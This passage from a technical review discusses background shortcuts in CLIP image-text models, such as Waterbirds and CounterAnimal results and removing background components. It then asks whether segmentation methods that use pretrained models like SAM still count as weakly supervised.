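The frozen SAM3 scored 83.5 per cent on VOC without using any VOC image labels, higher than every earlier system in the table. Image labels then added 6 points. These averages don't show how much background spill remains, or how results differ between usual and unusual backgrounds. The detailed results for boats and trains come mostly from the older methods.

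### Background habits in CLIP

An image-text model can introduce its own shortcuts, because the web photographs it learns from also show boats on water. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* tested this on Waterbirds in 2022. CLIP recognised 88.3 per cent of waterbirds on water and 70.1 per cent on land, compared with 99.1 per cent of landbirds on land and 90.5 per cent on water. The 18-point drop for waterbirds is not much smaller than the 24-point drop that Le and colleagues found after ordinary training on Waterbirds itself.

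*Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) reports a worse case, in which CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs. Its accuracy on spiders photographed against a beach was about 42 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Tests using pasted birds or a single pair of animals could be unrepresentative, so in 2024 Wang and colleagues introduced CounterAnimal, a collection of natural photographs meant to expose weaknesses in CLIP that ImageNet does not reveal. *SwordBench* (2026) describes the dataset as containing photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the iNaturalist application, divided into those with common backgrounds and those with uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass.

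A lower score on the second group would not prove that CLIP relies on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) criticises dividing the images by accuracy, because accuracy can fall for other reasons and a model can still use the background to reach a correct answer. If low accuracy helps decide which backgrounds count as difficult, some gap between the groups is inevitable. The paper instead measures which image regions affect the prediction, and tests 18 versions of CLIP on a new set of controlled image variants. In one example, CLIP recognises a water ouzel, a bird that lives by streams, from the surrounding water.

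*From What to How* (2025) tested whether models could tell images of a class from images that contained only a cue associated with it. CLIP did better than linear classifiers, and larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones. CLIP did worse with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and with words printed in the image.

Some of these shortcuts may be removable. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) breaks the last four layers of a large CLIP model into 4,096 components and describes each in words. A language model then rates how closely each description relates to background or location, and the method switches off the components with high ratings to make CLIP more robust on Waterbirds. For segmentation, removing all background components could be a mistake, because CLIP-ES can subtract a railroad only if CLIP recognises it.

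This is also why reliance on background does less harm in CLIP-ES than in an ordinary classifier. In the example above, rails raised the score for "train", but the map excluded them because they raised the score for "railroad" more. Reliance on background is still a problem when the background is missing from the word list, and when deciding whether a train is present at all.

### Whether this is still weak supervision

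Lee and colleagues write that the field accepts pretrained models in weakly supervised learning, but they concede that the use of saliency detectors trained on masks is open to dispute. To see how much EPS depends on such masks, they replaced the detector with one trained without human labels. The final VOC score fell from 71.0 to 68.8 per cent, still higher than the scores of the competing methods they listed. Most of the benefit evidently did not require human-drawn saliency masks.

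Nearly all the methods discussed so far use some outside supervision, since their classifiers start from networks trained on ImageNet labels. CLIP goes further by using captions, which name many more things but still describe whole images. SAM uses a different kind of supervision because it learned from masks, roughly a billion of them in its first version. A score obtained with SAM therefore can't show that image labels alone are enough to separate a train from its rails.

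That may not matter to someone who needs to segment a new collection of photographs, because the masks already exist and image labels are still the only new annotation. The benefit of those labels depends on how closely the images resemble the pretrained model's training data. On the aerial photographs of iSAID, frozen SAM3 scored 27.6 per cent mIoU, and training TAG on image labels raised this to 61.4. The best fully supervised model in Zhu and colleagues' comparison scored 69.7.

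A second version of TAG replaces human image labels with lists of the classes in each training image, generated by the language model Qwen3.8. This version scored 57.4 per cent on iSAID and 47.0 per cent on ADE20K, compared with 61.4 and 52.7 per cent with human labels. Any background bias in Qwen3.8 could now enter through the labels, for example if it lists a train whenever an image contains a railway.
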